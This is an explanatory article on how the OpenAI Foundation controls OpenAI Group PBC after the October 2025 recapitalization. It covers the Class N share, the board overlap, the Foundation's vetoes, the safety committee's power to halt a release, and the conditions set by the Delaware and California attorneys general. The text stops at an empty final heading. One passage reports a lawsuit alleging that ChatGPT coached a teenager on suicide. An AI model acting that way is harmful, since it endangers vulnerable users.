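# Nonprofit control of OpenAI after the 2025 recapitalization, and the conditions set by the state attorneys general

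## What is the OpenAI Foundation, and how does it sit above the company?

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit corporation that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT and one of the most valuable private companies in the world. The Foundation began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., and took its present name on October 28, 2025, the day OpenAI completed a reorganization. It gives money to charitable causes and decides who sits on the company's board. Its mission, which the company shares, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do most of the work that people do) benefits all of humanity.

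Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the Foundation is the largest charity in the country. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) breaks down its holdings at the end of 2025 into about $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and $26.8 billion of rights to more of it. Grants that year came to only about $41 million, but just the last two months of 2025 fell after the reorganization, and Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to technical defenses against AI's risks. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. All of the $167 billion is a claim on a single business, so the charity whose job is to hold that business to its mission also grows richer as the business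 does.

### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and fiduciary duties

A nonprofit corporation has directors and officers like any other corporation, but no owners to receive a profit. So although it may earn a great deal of money, it must spend that money on the purpose written into its founding document, the certificate of incorporation.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation that has owners and can sell stock, pay dividends and list on an exchange. Unlike an ordinary company's charter, its charter names a public benefit, which directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' financial interests. The general law leaves directors wide room to decide how much that benefit counts. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the company as "required to advance its stated mission" and to consider the interests of everyone with a stake in it. This description is fair but incomplete,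 because on safety and security the company's charter goes further and lets directors consider only the mission. A PBC's conduct still depends heavily on who chooses its directors.

A fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward the corporation and its purpose. Care means learning the facts and thinking before deciding, and loyalty means putting the corporation's interests ahead of one's own. In an ordinary business, directors must, for most purposes, act for the shareholders' gain. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries", according to the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed on October 27, 2025. Anyone who sits on both the Foundation's board and the company's board owes duties in both roles, and the memorandum requires them to take annual training on those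 duties.

Legal duties have little force unless someone can go to court over a breach. Shareholders can do this in a business, but a charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to hire a lawyer. American states therefore give the job of enforcing a charity's duties to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

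The attorneys general of Delaware, Kathy Jennings, and California, Rob Bonta, have this role for OpenAI. Jennings has it because the nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. Bonta has it because the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets in California, whose charity-supervision statute covers out-of-state nonprofits that do either. Both can investigate, object, negotiate and sue, but they do not run the Foundation, choose its directors or vote on whether to release a model.

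### From the 2015 nonprofit to the 2025 recapitalization

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Donations couldn't cover the computing power its research needed, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit governed the subsidiary, which capped investors' returns. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, investors could receive up to 100 times the value of their original stake, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, which was the case its founders had in mind.

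By the end of 2024 OpenAI wanted to remove the cap on investors' profits. It wrote then that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors on this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its first plan, abandoned in May 2025, would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The revised plan kept that control and dropped only the cap. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the company's reasoning that capped profits made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not once there were many strong competitors. That argument is about how to pay investors and has no bearing on who should appoint the directors. The final deal handled the two matters separately.

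OpenAI completed its recapitalization on October 28, 2025, turning the capped-profit company into OpenAI Group PBC and giving its owners ordinary stock with no ceiling on returns. Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection, conditional on a list of commitments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

### Four layers, and one person in three of them

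At the top is the Foundation itself. Nobody owns it, so no shareholder can vote its directors out or sell it to someone else.

The Foundation's board makes the Foundation's decisions. OpenAI's structure page lists eight directors: Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Three more joined in 2026, bringing the total to eleven. In July the Foundation announced the appointment of David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. In September it added Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating AI models for the US government.

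The Foundation appoints all members of the company's board and can replace them at any time, a right it holds through a special class of shares (Class N stock). The board oversees the business and, as in any corporation, hires the chief executive and can dismiss him.

The chief executive, Altman, is the bottom layer of this structure, the one with daily command of the staff, computers and models. By August 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, was running day-to-day operations while Altman remained chief executive, according to *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (Parekh, 2026). A check on the chief executive therefore has to work against the management team that Altman heads.

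Authority therefore runs from the charity down to the chief executive, but the same people occupy several layers. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, counts eleven Foundation directors and finds that all but two also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Christiano, who serves on that committee. Both attend the company's board meetings as observers without a vote. OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance". Two boards with different members might well pull the company in different directions, but the Foundation may at some point need to do that to restrain the company. Nine of its eleven directors would then have to decide whether to overrule a board on which they sit.

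Altman, the company's chief executive, is one of the nine and a director of both the company and the Foundation. The report card's count shows that he still held both seats in October 2026. He has only one vote on a board of eleven, but he ordinarily takes part when the people who could overrule or replace him discuss the business he runs.

### Who owns the shares

At closing in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, the company's largest outside investor, held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Later fundraising has diluted these stakes. Transformer cites reports that Altman was not taking any equity in the new company.

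The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain shares in the future if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The higher the price at the end of the 15 years, the more shares the Foundation gets. When the deal closed, OpenAI had not said how many shares that would be, Transformer noted. The warrant partly replaces the Foundation's old claim on profits above the cap, but people disagree about whether it replaces enough of it. According to Transformer, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. The dispute matters for how much the Foundation will have to give away, but it does not affect who controls the company.

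At OpenAI Group, the right to appoint directors is separate from share ownership. At closing, the Foundation could appoint every director with a 26% stake, while Microsoft, the largest single shareholder at 27%, could appoint none. In most companies, shareholders elect directors, so two holders with stakes this close in size would have to bargain. Before the deal closed, OpenAI had described the nonprofit's continuing control as "paired with an equity stake".

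Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the company's board. The memorandum supports this, since it ties the Foundation's control to its special shares and leaves any decision to give those up with the Foundation's board. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, and they offer the point as a warning to people thinking of buying OpenAI's stock. It is mildly reassuring for people worried about the mission, because new investors can shrink the Foundation's percentage without affecting its right to choose the directors.

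### Legal power and practical power

The right to choose directors does not guarantee the power to stop Altman from doing something. Whether any of these arrangements can stop him depends on two tests, and an arrangement can pass one but fail the other.

- Does someone other than the chief executive have the *legal power* to say no?
- Do they have the *practical power* to say it and prevail?

Legal power is the easier of the two to establish because it is set out in charters, contracts, the memorandum and the Delaware commitments. For example, the documents explicitly give the Foundation the right to replace the company's directors, and Altman has no veto over it.

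Using this power in practice takes more than legal authority. A majority of the Foundation's directors would have to learn of the problem in time and agree that it was bad enough to act, and most of them also sit on the board they would be acting against. They would need to have replacements ready, and they would need employees, investors and suppliers to accept the result, since any of these groups can make a lawful decision too damaging to keep. OpenAI's directors learned this in November 2023, when they removed Altman as chief executive and reinstated him five days later.

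Microsoft cannot appoint a director, but it may still have a lot of practical power over OpenAI, which depends on it for cloud services. Fortune reported that OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of these services as part of the 2025 deal.

Critics of the recapitalization have mostly questioned whether the nonprofit exercises its control in practice. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory" because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". That lends his claim some support but doesn't settle it, since the board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023 was at least an attempt. Control that is not visibly used may also still have an effect, because managers who expect a refusal tend not to ask, and outsiders can't easily tell this from control that has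 no effect. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, said in November 2025 that how OpenAI implemented the new structure might matter more than the legal outcome, and it named five indicators to watch over the following year.

The best evidence that a board or committee has power in practice would be a case in which it refused something management wanted and management complied. Where no such case is on record, the evidence is indirect: who the directors are, what they are told and how soon, and what they would lose by insisting.

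## What did the two attorneys general obtain?

The nonprofit came close to losing its right to choose the company's directors. Under the plan OpenAI (2024) published on December 27, 2024, a new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC, valued by independent financial advisers. OpenAI complained that the old structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of the people who would finance the mission, but supporters of nonprofit control thought the structure was meant to do that.

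Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news of the planned conversion. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser, so it did not have to take OpenAI's figures on trust. In California, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation by Rob Bonta's office that covered the original plan and then its replacement.

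### The campaign and the reversal

Opponents of the plan disagreed about what to ask for. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to have the charity's assets valued and given to organizations independent of OpenAI. The precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. It gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

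Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter published in April 2025 whose supporters included former OpenAI employees, argued that the nonprofit should keep control because no amount of money would serve the mission better than control of a leading AI company. It also warned that under the plan only shareholders could sue if the PBC's directors neglected the mission, and that shareholders would mostly not want the mission enforced.

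OpenAI yielded on May 5 and agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. In a letter to employees quoted by Fortune (2025), Sam Altman attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with both attorneys general's offices. Management may have had its own reasons to like nonprofit control, since special voting rights for the nonprofit would protect the people already in charge as well as the mission. Elon Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering such rights to fend off a hostile takeover.

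### What five more months of bargaining added

The May announcement did not define "control". Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to the attorneys general again a week later, pointing out that directors chosen by the nonprofit would still have to balance profit against the mission. It asked for the company's certificate of incorporation to include a primary duty to the mission. It also asked for the nonprofit to have the power to fire the company's executives and directors or, failing that, for some other independent means of enforcement.

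OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which its lawyers sent to Bonta on May 15, denied that the nonprofit was converting into a business. It promised the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, the power to remove them at any time, and the right to block changes to the mission or a sale of the company. It said OpenAI was in a hurry because many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds under the old structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring. The states could therefore demand a lot in return for their consent, though refusing it would also have put the finances of a major California employer at risk.

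OpenAI had already offered the main control rights in May, so the attorneys general's later gains mostly concerned safety and oversight. The May letter said that the company's directors would balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. By September 11, Taylor (2025) had promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the mission would guide safety decisions. The October terms went further and barred directors from considering anything except the mission on safety and security issues. They also kept the Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit and gave the states regular meetings and advance notice of major changes.

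Not For Private Gain asked for a primary duty to the mission on all subjects and for the nonprofit to have the power to fire executives, but the attorneys general did not obtain either. To remove Altman as chief executive, the Foundation would have to work through the company's board.

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13. OpenAI and the state signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27, and Jennings announced Delaware's Statement of No Objection the next day.

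### The structure before, as proposed and as agreed

Not For Private Gain's November statement compares the final terms with the old structure and the original proposal. The table below draws on that comparison and on the documents themselves.

| | Before 2025 | Original proposal, December 2024 | Final terms, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the board | The nonprofit's board managed the business through a company it wholly owned | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in the minority | The Foundation appoints every director; it can remove them, and so, within limits, can other shareholders |
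| What directors owe | The mission comes before profit | A balance between the mission, shareholders and others | The mission alone on safety and security; a balance on everything else |
| Who oversees safety | The nonprofit's board and its committee | The company, with no stated role for the nonprofit | The Foundation's committee, which can halt a release |
| What the states can see | The whole business, through their power over the nonprofit, but with no scheduled meetings | The nonprofit's charitable work | The Foundation's decisions and OpenAI's compliance, with regular meetings and notice of major changes |

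The comparison mostly matches the documents, with one exception. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI had not committed to making the mission the PBC's public benefit, but the December 2024 plan names "the OpenAI mission as its public benefit interest". The comparison is more accurate than some press coverage about the power to remove directors. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* lists a "sole authority to appoint and remove directors", whereas the memorandum uses "sole" only for appointing them.

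The final terms are much stronger than the original proposal but, at least on paper, weaker than the structure before 2025. Obsolete notes that OpenAI had a string of scandals while the nonprofit was nominally in full control, so the old structure may not have restrained the company much in practice.

### The conditions in one line each

Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. California's memorandum sets out OpenAI's side of the bargain in 21 paragraphs, numbered here as they are there:

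1. The Foundation and the company keep their headquarters in California.
2. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them while it holds the Class N stock.
3. The company has the same mission as the Foundation.
4. The company publishes the OpenAI Charter, a statement of its principles.
5. The Foundation's directors owe duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public.
6. The Foundation's board makes sure that it carries out its charitable purpose.
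7. The company needs the Foundation's written approval for certain major changes.
8. Directors consider only the mission on safety and security.
9. The committee belongs to the Foundation and has an approval right over the company's safety actions.
10. The committee's chair stays off the company's board but may observe its meetings.
11. The committee can require safety measures or halt a release.
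12. OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others.
13. The company gives the Foundation research, technology and staff support for free.
14. Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board.
15. Independent directors form a majority of the company's board.
16. The company has conflict-of-interest policies and three committees made up only of independent directors.
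17. The company reports publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
18. Foundation directors and company executives make themselves available for regular meetings with the attorney general's office.
19. The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain major changes.
20. The Foundation pays the attorney general's reasonable costs of reviewing those changes.
21. People who sit on both boards take annual training on their duties.

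Some of these conditions added little to OpenAI's existing obligations. The Foundation's directors, for example, already owed duties to its mission, and a charity must carry out its charitable purpose even without an agreement.

Not For Private Gain's footnotes match 17 of these paragraphs to paragraphs in the Delaware statement, so the two states obtained largely the same terms. Only California obtained the headquarters promise. Delaware's announcement, which summarizes its commitments, also differs in wording from California's memorandum. It describes the company as "using the principles" in the Charter, while California's text commits the company to publishing them. Delaware calls for at least two directors, including the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. California calls for this of the chair and one "current" Foundation director, which might exclude someone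 who joins the board later. Delaware's announcement also mentions advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but it doesn't include California's 21-day notice period or its list of which changes count.

### Headquarters, teenagers, the Charter and free access

The headquarters promise is subject to the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties. If the directors decided that the mission required a move, they could probably make it after giving 21 days' notice. Obsolete says OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way, though Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. Among other things, California wanted jobs and tax revenue, and the memorandum's opening paragraphs mention both. Keeping the Foundation in the state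 also helps preserve Bonta's authority over it.

The promise about teenagers followed several deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had coached him on how to commit suicide. In September the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that "the recent deaths are unacceptable" and that they would enforce the safe deployment of AI as part of OpenAI's charitable mission. In October they obtained a promise that OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others. The promise specifies no measure, standard or deadline, so it would be hard for OpenAI to breach it without abandoning such measures altogether.

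The Charter matters mainly for an unusual clause that commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The original proposal had not mentioned the Charter. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office calling it "one of the key concessions that we got", but says the clause isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. Publishing the Charter gives critics a standard to hold OpenAI to, but it is doubtful that anyone could use it to make OpenAI stop competing.

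The Foundation's free access to the company's resources is a more substantial right. The company must provide any research, intellectual property, AI models, technical support or employees that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, without charge, under a contract that can end only with the Foundation's written consent. Access to research must preserve its commercial value. If they disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. Delaware's summary includes the right of access but not the board's power to settle such disagreements.

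Under the memorandum, if the Foundation wanted twenty of the company's safety researchers to check a model before release, the company could object but could not make the final decision. This could matter a great deal, because part-time directors can't examine a frontier AI model by themselves. Not For Private Gain urged the Foundation to give its safety committee full-time staff and outside experts. But most of the Foundation directors who would make the request are also directors of the company, which weakens the arrangement.

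### Was the charity paid enough?

In January 2025 the nonprofit's proposed stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of OpenAI depending on the valuation used. By September OpenAI was promising more than $100 billion, and the final stake was 26%, worth about $130 billion. Part of that increase came because OpenAI itself had become more valuable. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged both officials to reject the $100 billion offer, arguing that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

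The dispute is about the nonprofit giving up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. As a simplified comparison, suppose OpenAI eventually pays out a total of V, and the caps limit investors to C. The nonprofit's old claim would be worth roughly V − C, and a 26% stake would be worth 0.26V, so the old claim would be worth more whenever V exceeds C/0.74.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz cites columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps totaled about $272 billion. At that figure, the old claim is worth more once V passes about $370 billion, and the recapitalization valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. But OpenAI had raised more money since that estimate, and Mowshowitz thinks it was too low to begin with. If C were twice as large, V would have to pass about $735 billion. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps,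 so outsiders can't calculate this properly. Mowshowitz puts the charity's loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps more than $500 billion.

The warrant gives some of this back. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would have to be worth over $5 trillion to meet the warrant's tenfold threshold. The Information reported, according to Obsolete, that the Foundation might receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a $5 trillion valuation. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution. This seems right but a little overstated, because OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, not on how early the price passes the threshold.

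OpenAI's best defense is that the company's value was not fixed. If investors had pulled out, the nonprofit would have had a claim on the profits of a much weaker company. Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps on existing shares. That is a good reply about fundraising, but Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring and would have wanted something in return for its consent.

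The attorneys general did not publicly settle whether the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Bonta's agreement not to object relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Jennings made financial fairness one of her three aims, and Moelis advised her, but her announcement gives no valuation. On the public evidence, the nonprofit probably did well out of the exchange if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and gave up a great deal if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined.

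### First reactions

Jennings argued that the deal would put safety first and keep the nonprofit in control while allowing OpenAI to continue innovating. She called it the product of "a long and intensive negotiation". Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose. Both promised to keep watching OpenAI, and Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

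Some of the plan's opponents were pleasantly surprised. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not For Private Gain, told Obsolete that there were two "silver linings", the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters and the committee's authority to halt a release. Hedley thought the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors was worth much less, because the two boards were then identical except for Zico Kolter. Todor Markov, another former employee, also called the outcome better than expected. Markov thought the directors' duty to the mission partly made up for the overlap, since the attorneys general could enforce that duty. Even Mowshowitz, despite the talk of theft, was "reasonably happy" with the control terms, but would have liked the Foundation to be able to appoint or fire the chief executive directly.

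Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory", compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that would serve the business's interests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, saw a "pretty active role" for the safety committee in the deal, but said its value would depend on who its members were, how active they were and what relationship they had with OpenAI.

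## How does the Foundation control the company's board?

The Foundation controls the company's board through a single share of stock. Shareholders elect the directors of a Delaware corporation, normally with one vote per share, but the certificate of incorporation can create classes of stock with different voting rights. Founders of technology companies often hold a class with ten votes per share. OpenAI's certificate creates Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds.

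### The Class N share

OpenAI filed the company's certificate of incorporation in Delaware on the day of the recapitalization. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) explain its central voting rule in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*: as long as the Foundation owns one share of Class N stock, it has a majority of the votes in any election of directors, however many other shares the company issues. According to Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, and the one share above the round number is probably the Class N share.

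Under Delaware's usual voting rules, whoever has a majority of the votes can fill every seat on a board. Other OpenAI shareholders may therefore be able to vote but not to elect anyone, which is why the memorandum can describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole".

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board decides how the Foundation uses its share. The board's members choose their own colleagues and successors. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* reports that the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws let a majority of its directors add or remove board members. If a simple majority still decides such matters, six of the eleven Foundation directors can change the membership of both the Foundation's board and the company's.

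The Foundation has used its power to appoint directors, most recently when David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. There is no public sign that it has ever removed one.

### Who else can remove a director?

The Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, but neither the memorandum nor the announcement on Delaware News (2025) uses that word for its power to remove them. OpenAI's structure page correctly states that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time" but omits that other shareholders can also remove them.

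The certificate lets shareholders remove directors. Fried and Reiter say this takes two-thirds of the voting power held outside the Foundation, and that at most a third of the board can be removed in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain gives the same annual limit but says the vote requires two-thirds of the company's shareholders. It adds that the Foundation's ordinary shares would make it harder to remove a director the Foundation supported, which implies that those shares count in the vote. Fried and Reiter exclude them.

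Suppose each ordinary share has one vote and ownership is as it was at closing, when the Foundation had 26 of every 100 shares and everyone else had 74. To remove a director, shareholders would need about 49 of those 74 on Fried and Reiter's reading, and about 67, or 90%, on Not For Private Gain's. Fried and Reiter's reading is probably right, because they are more specific about whose votes count. Either way, Microsoft's 27 shares were enough to block a removal, because the other investors and employees together had only 47.

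Delaware's default rule on removing directors would have been better for the Foundation. Section 141(k) of the state's General Corporation Law lets the holders of a majority of the votes for directors remove a director with or without cause, with some exceptions for boards with staggered terms or cumulative voting. Since the Class N share has that majority, nobody could have used the default rule to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. The certificate therefore gives outside investors more power over removals than the statute would.

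Investors' power to remove directors gives them little control over the company's board. The board has nine members, so investors could remove up to three in a year, and the Foundation could immediately fill the empty seats with its own choices. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power has "little bite", but Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Such a campaign would be unpleasant for the directors targeted and might make others more cautious, but it could not give investors a majority of the board unless the Foundation cooperated.

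### From the company's board to the chief executive

Since the Foundation can't dismiss executives directly, it would have to proceed in stages if it wanted a new chief executive and the company's board disagreed:

1. The Foundation's board votes to replace some of the company's directors.
2. The Foundation, acting as the holder of the Class N share, removes those directors and elects others. Delaware law lets a shareholder with enough votes do this in writing, without a meeting, unless the certificate forbids it.
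3. The company's new board votes to dismiss the chief executive and appoints a successor.

Replacing most of the company's board might not be enough to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) summarizes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Schizer, bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to vote for the chief executive's dismissal. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss him. This is a newsletter's account of evidence from one side of a lawsuit, so it deserves some caution.

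Altman is the only executive among the nine directors, which leaves eight non-employees. Two-thirds of eight is a little over five, so dismissing him would take six votes, and three directors could keep him in his job by refusing. (Shopifreaks gives the number of allies he needed in May 2026 as two, when the board had seven voting members. That fits two-thirds of all seven directors better than two-thirds of the six who were not employees.)

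The Foundation could still get around three holdouts by replacing them. If three of the eight supported Altman and five wanted him to go, the five wouldn't have enough votes on the company's board to dismiss him. But Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also vote on the Foundation's board, and if they sided with the five, seven of its eleven directors would favor replacing the holdouts. This would also work against four holdouts, by six votes to five, but not against five. So the supermajority rule probably can't protect a chief executive whom most of the Foundation's directors want to remove. They would have to replace the holdouts first, though, which is slower and more public than a single vote and gives employees and investors more time to organize against them.

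### Six actions that need the Foundation's approval

The Foundation also has a set of vetoes. Paragraph 7 of the memorandum lists six things that the company cannot do without the Foundation's prior written approval, for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock:

1. Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines, the rules for how its board works.
2. Amend any part of Article III of the certificate, which contains the mission. Fried and Reiter's quotations place the mission-only rule in the same article, so this veto protects that rule as well.
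3. Sell its material assets or go through a "Deemed Liquidation Event". This is a term from venture-capital contracts for a deal, usually a merger or a sale of control, that pays out shareholders as if the company had closed down. The company needs approval before it signs a binding agreement, so it can't present the Foundation with a finished deal.
4. Issue more Class N shares, which could otherwise give someone else a part in choosing directors.
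5. Create or issue other stock that can vote for directors, or add such a vote to existing stock, with an exception for Class B stock.
6. Change the certificate or bylaws in a way that would harm the Class N holder "disproportionately and adversely". This includes changes made through a merger, which companies can otherwise use to rewrite shareholders' rights without a direct amendment.

The Class B exception lets the company, without asking the Foundation, authorize any number of additional Class B shares and issue them "in connection with any acquisition transaction or similar transaction". For example, OpenAI could buy a start-up and pay its owners in Class B stock. Selling Class B stock to raise cash appears to fall outside the exception, unless "similar transaction" is read very broadly.

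Class B holders presumably vote for directors, since an exception would otherwise be unnecessary, but they can't outvote the Class N share. The exception might matter more for removals, because new Class B shares would probably count in the vote to remove up to a third of the board. If OpenAI issued many of these shares to owners friendly to management, hostile investors would find it harder to reach the two-thirds needed for removal.

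All six vetoes let the Foundation stop something, and none lets it start anything. The list also leaves out much of what a chief executive does, including setting budgets, borrowing, hiring executives and buying things. For example, the *OpenAI Report Card* mentions a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum. Since OpenAI was the buyer and was not selling assets, a contract like this would not seem to need the Foundation's approval, despite its size. (Safety decisions have a separate approval process, which runs through the Safety and Security Committee.)

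Investors might challenge a veto in court. Fried and Reiter think the Foundation, as the company's controller, may owe duties to the company and its investors when it blocks a transaction. They doubt these duties would constrain it much, because the directors of a PBC have wide freedom to put the public benefit ahead of profit.

The history of Ben & Jerry's suggests that a veto is much more useful when its holder also appoints the board. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and had authority over the brand's "social mission". Unilever kept control of operations and finances. In July 2021 the independent directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever overrode them the next year by giving the licensee everything it needed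 to sell the ice cream there permanently.

Fried and Reiter take this as a warning that directors who answer only to a mission can harm both investors and the mission. But the directors in this case also had no control over the people running the business. The Foundation is in a stronger position because it could replace a company board that tried to bypass it.

### What happens if the Foundation sells shares or new investors arrive?

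News reports sometimes confuse the Foundation's ordinary shares with its control of the board. For instance, Fortune (2026) wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control" in the recapitalization. The 74% is only the portion of the company's stock that other shareholders owned.

If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, as Aguilar and Bracy imagined, it would keep the Class N share, and with it the power to appoint and remove directors and all six vetoes. The buyers would join the shareholders who can remove up to a third of the board, on Fried and Reiter's reading of that rule, but the Foundation would still fill the vacancies. A sale might make the Foundation a better guardian because its wealth would depend less on the company's share price, though it would still have the warrant.

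New investment has a similar effect. Imagine that the company has 100 shares, of which the Foundation owns 26, and that it sells 15.6 new shares to investors. The Foundation still owns 26, but the total is now 115.6, so its stake has dropped to 22.5%. The new shares make up about 13.5% of the enlarged total. The same answer comes from a formula that works for any dilution in which the Foundation neither buys nor sells:

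new shares as a fraction of the enlarged total = 1 − (new stake ÷ old stake) = 1 − (22.5 ÷ 26) ≈ 0.135

The Foundation would still appoint all of the directors after this sale, and even if its stake fell to 1%.

The Foundation's current stake is uncertain. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gave it as 26% in November 2026, but the OpenAI page it links to gives that figure only "as of the closing" in October 2025. OpenAI has since issued shares to new investors, so the stake is almost certainly lower now. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the stake at close to $200 billion. That would be 26% of a company worth about $770 billion or 22.5% of one worth about $890 billion, so the percentage can't be calculated without a reliable valuation of OpenAI from the same date.

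### Giving up the share

The company can't take away the Foundation's Class N share, but the Foundation's board can give it up. The Foundation would then lose both its vetoes and its power to appoint directors, since it has them only while it holds the share.

The terms don't ban the Foundation outright from giving up control of the company, but its directors would face some obstacles. They would find it hard to explain how giving up control served the mission unless the Foundation received something very valuable in return, and they would have to notify California before consenting to a change of control. However, nine of the eleven people who would make the decision are also directors of the company. The terms therefore protect the Foundation well against outsiders and the company's management, but less well against the Foundation's own board.

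### Is this more than the nonprofit already had?

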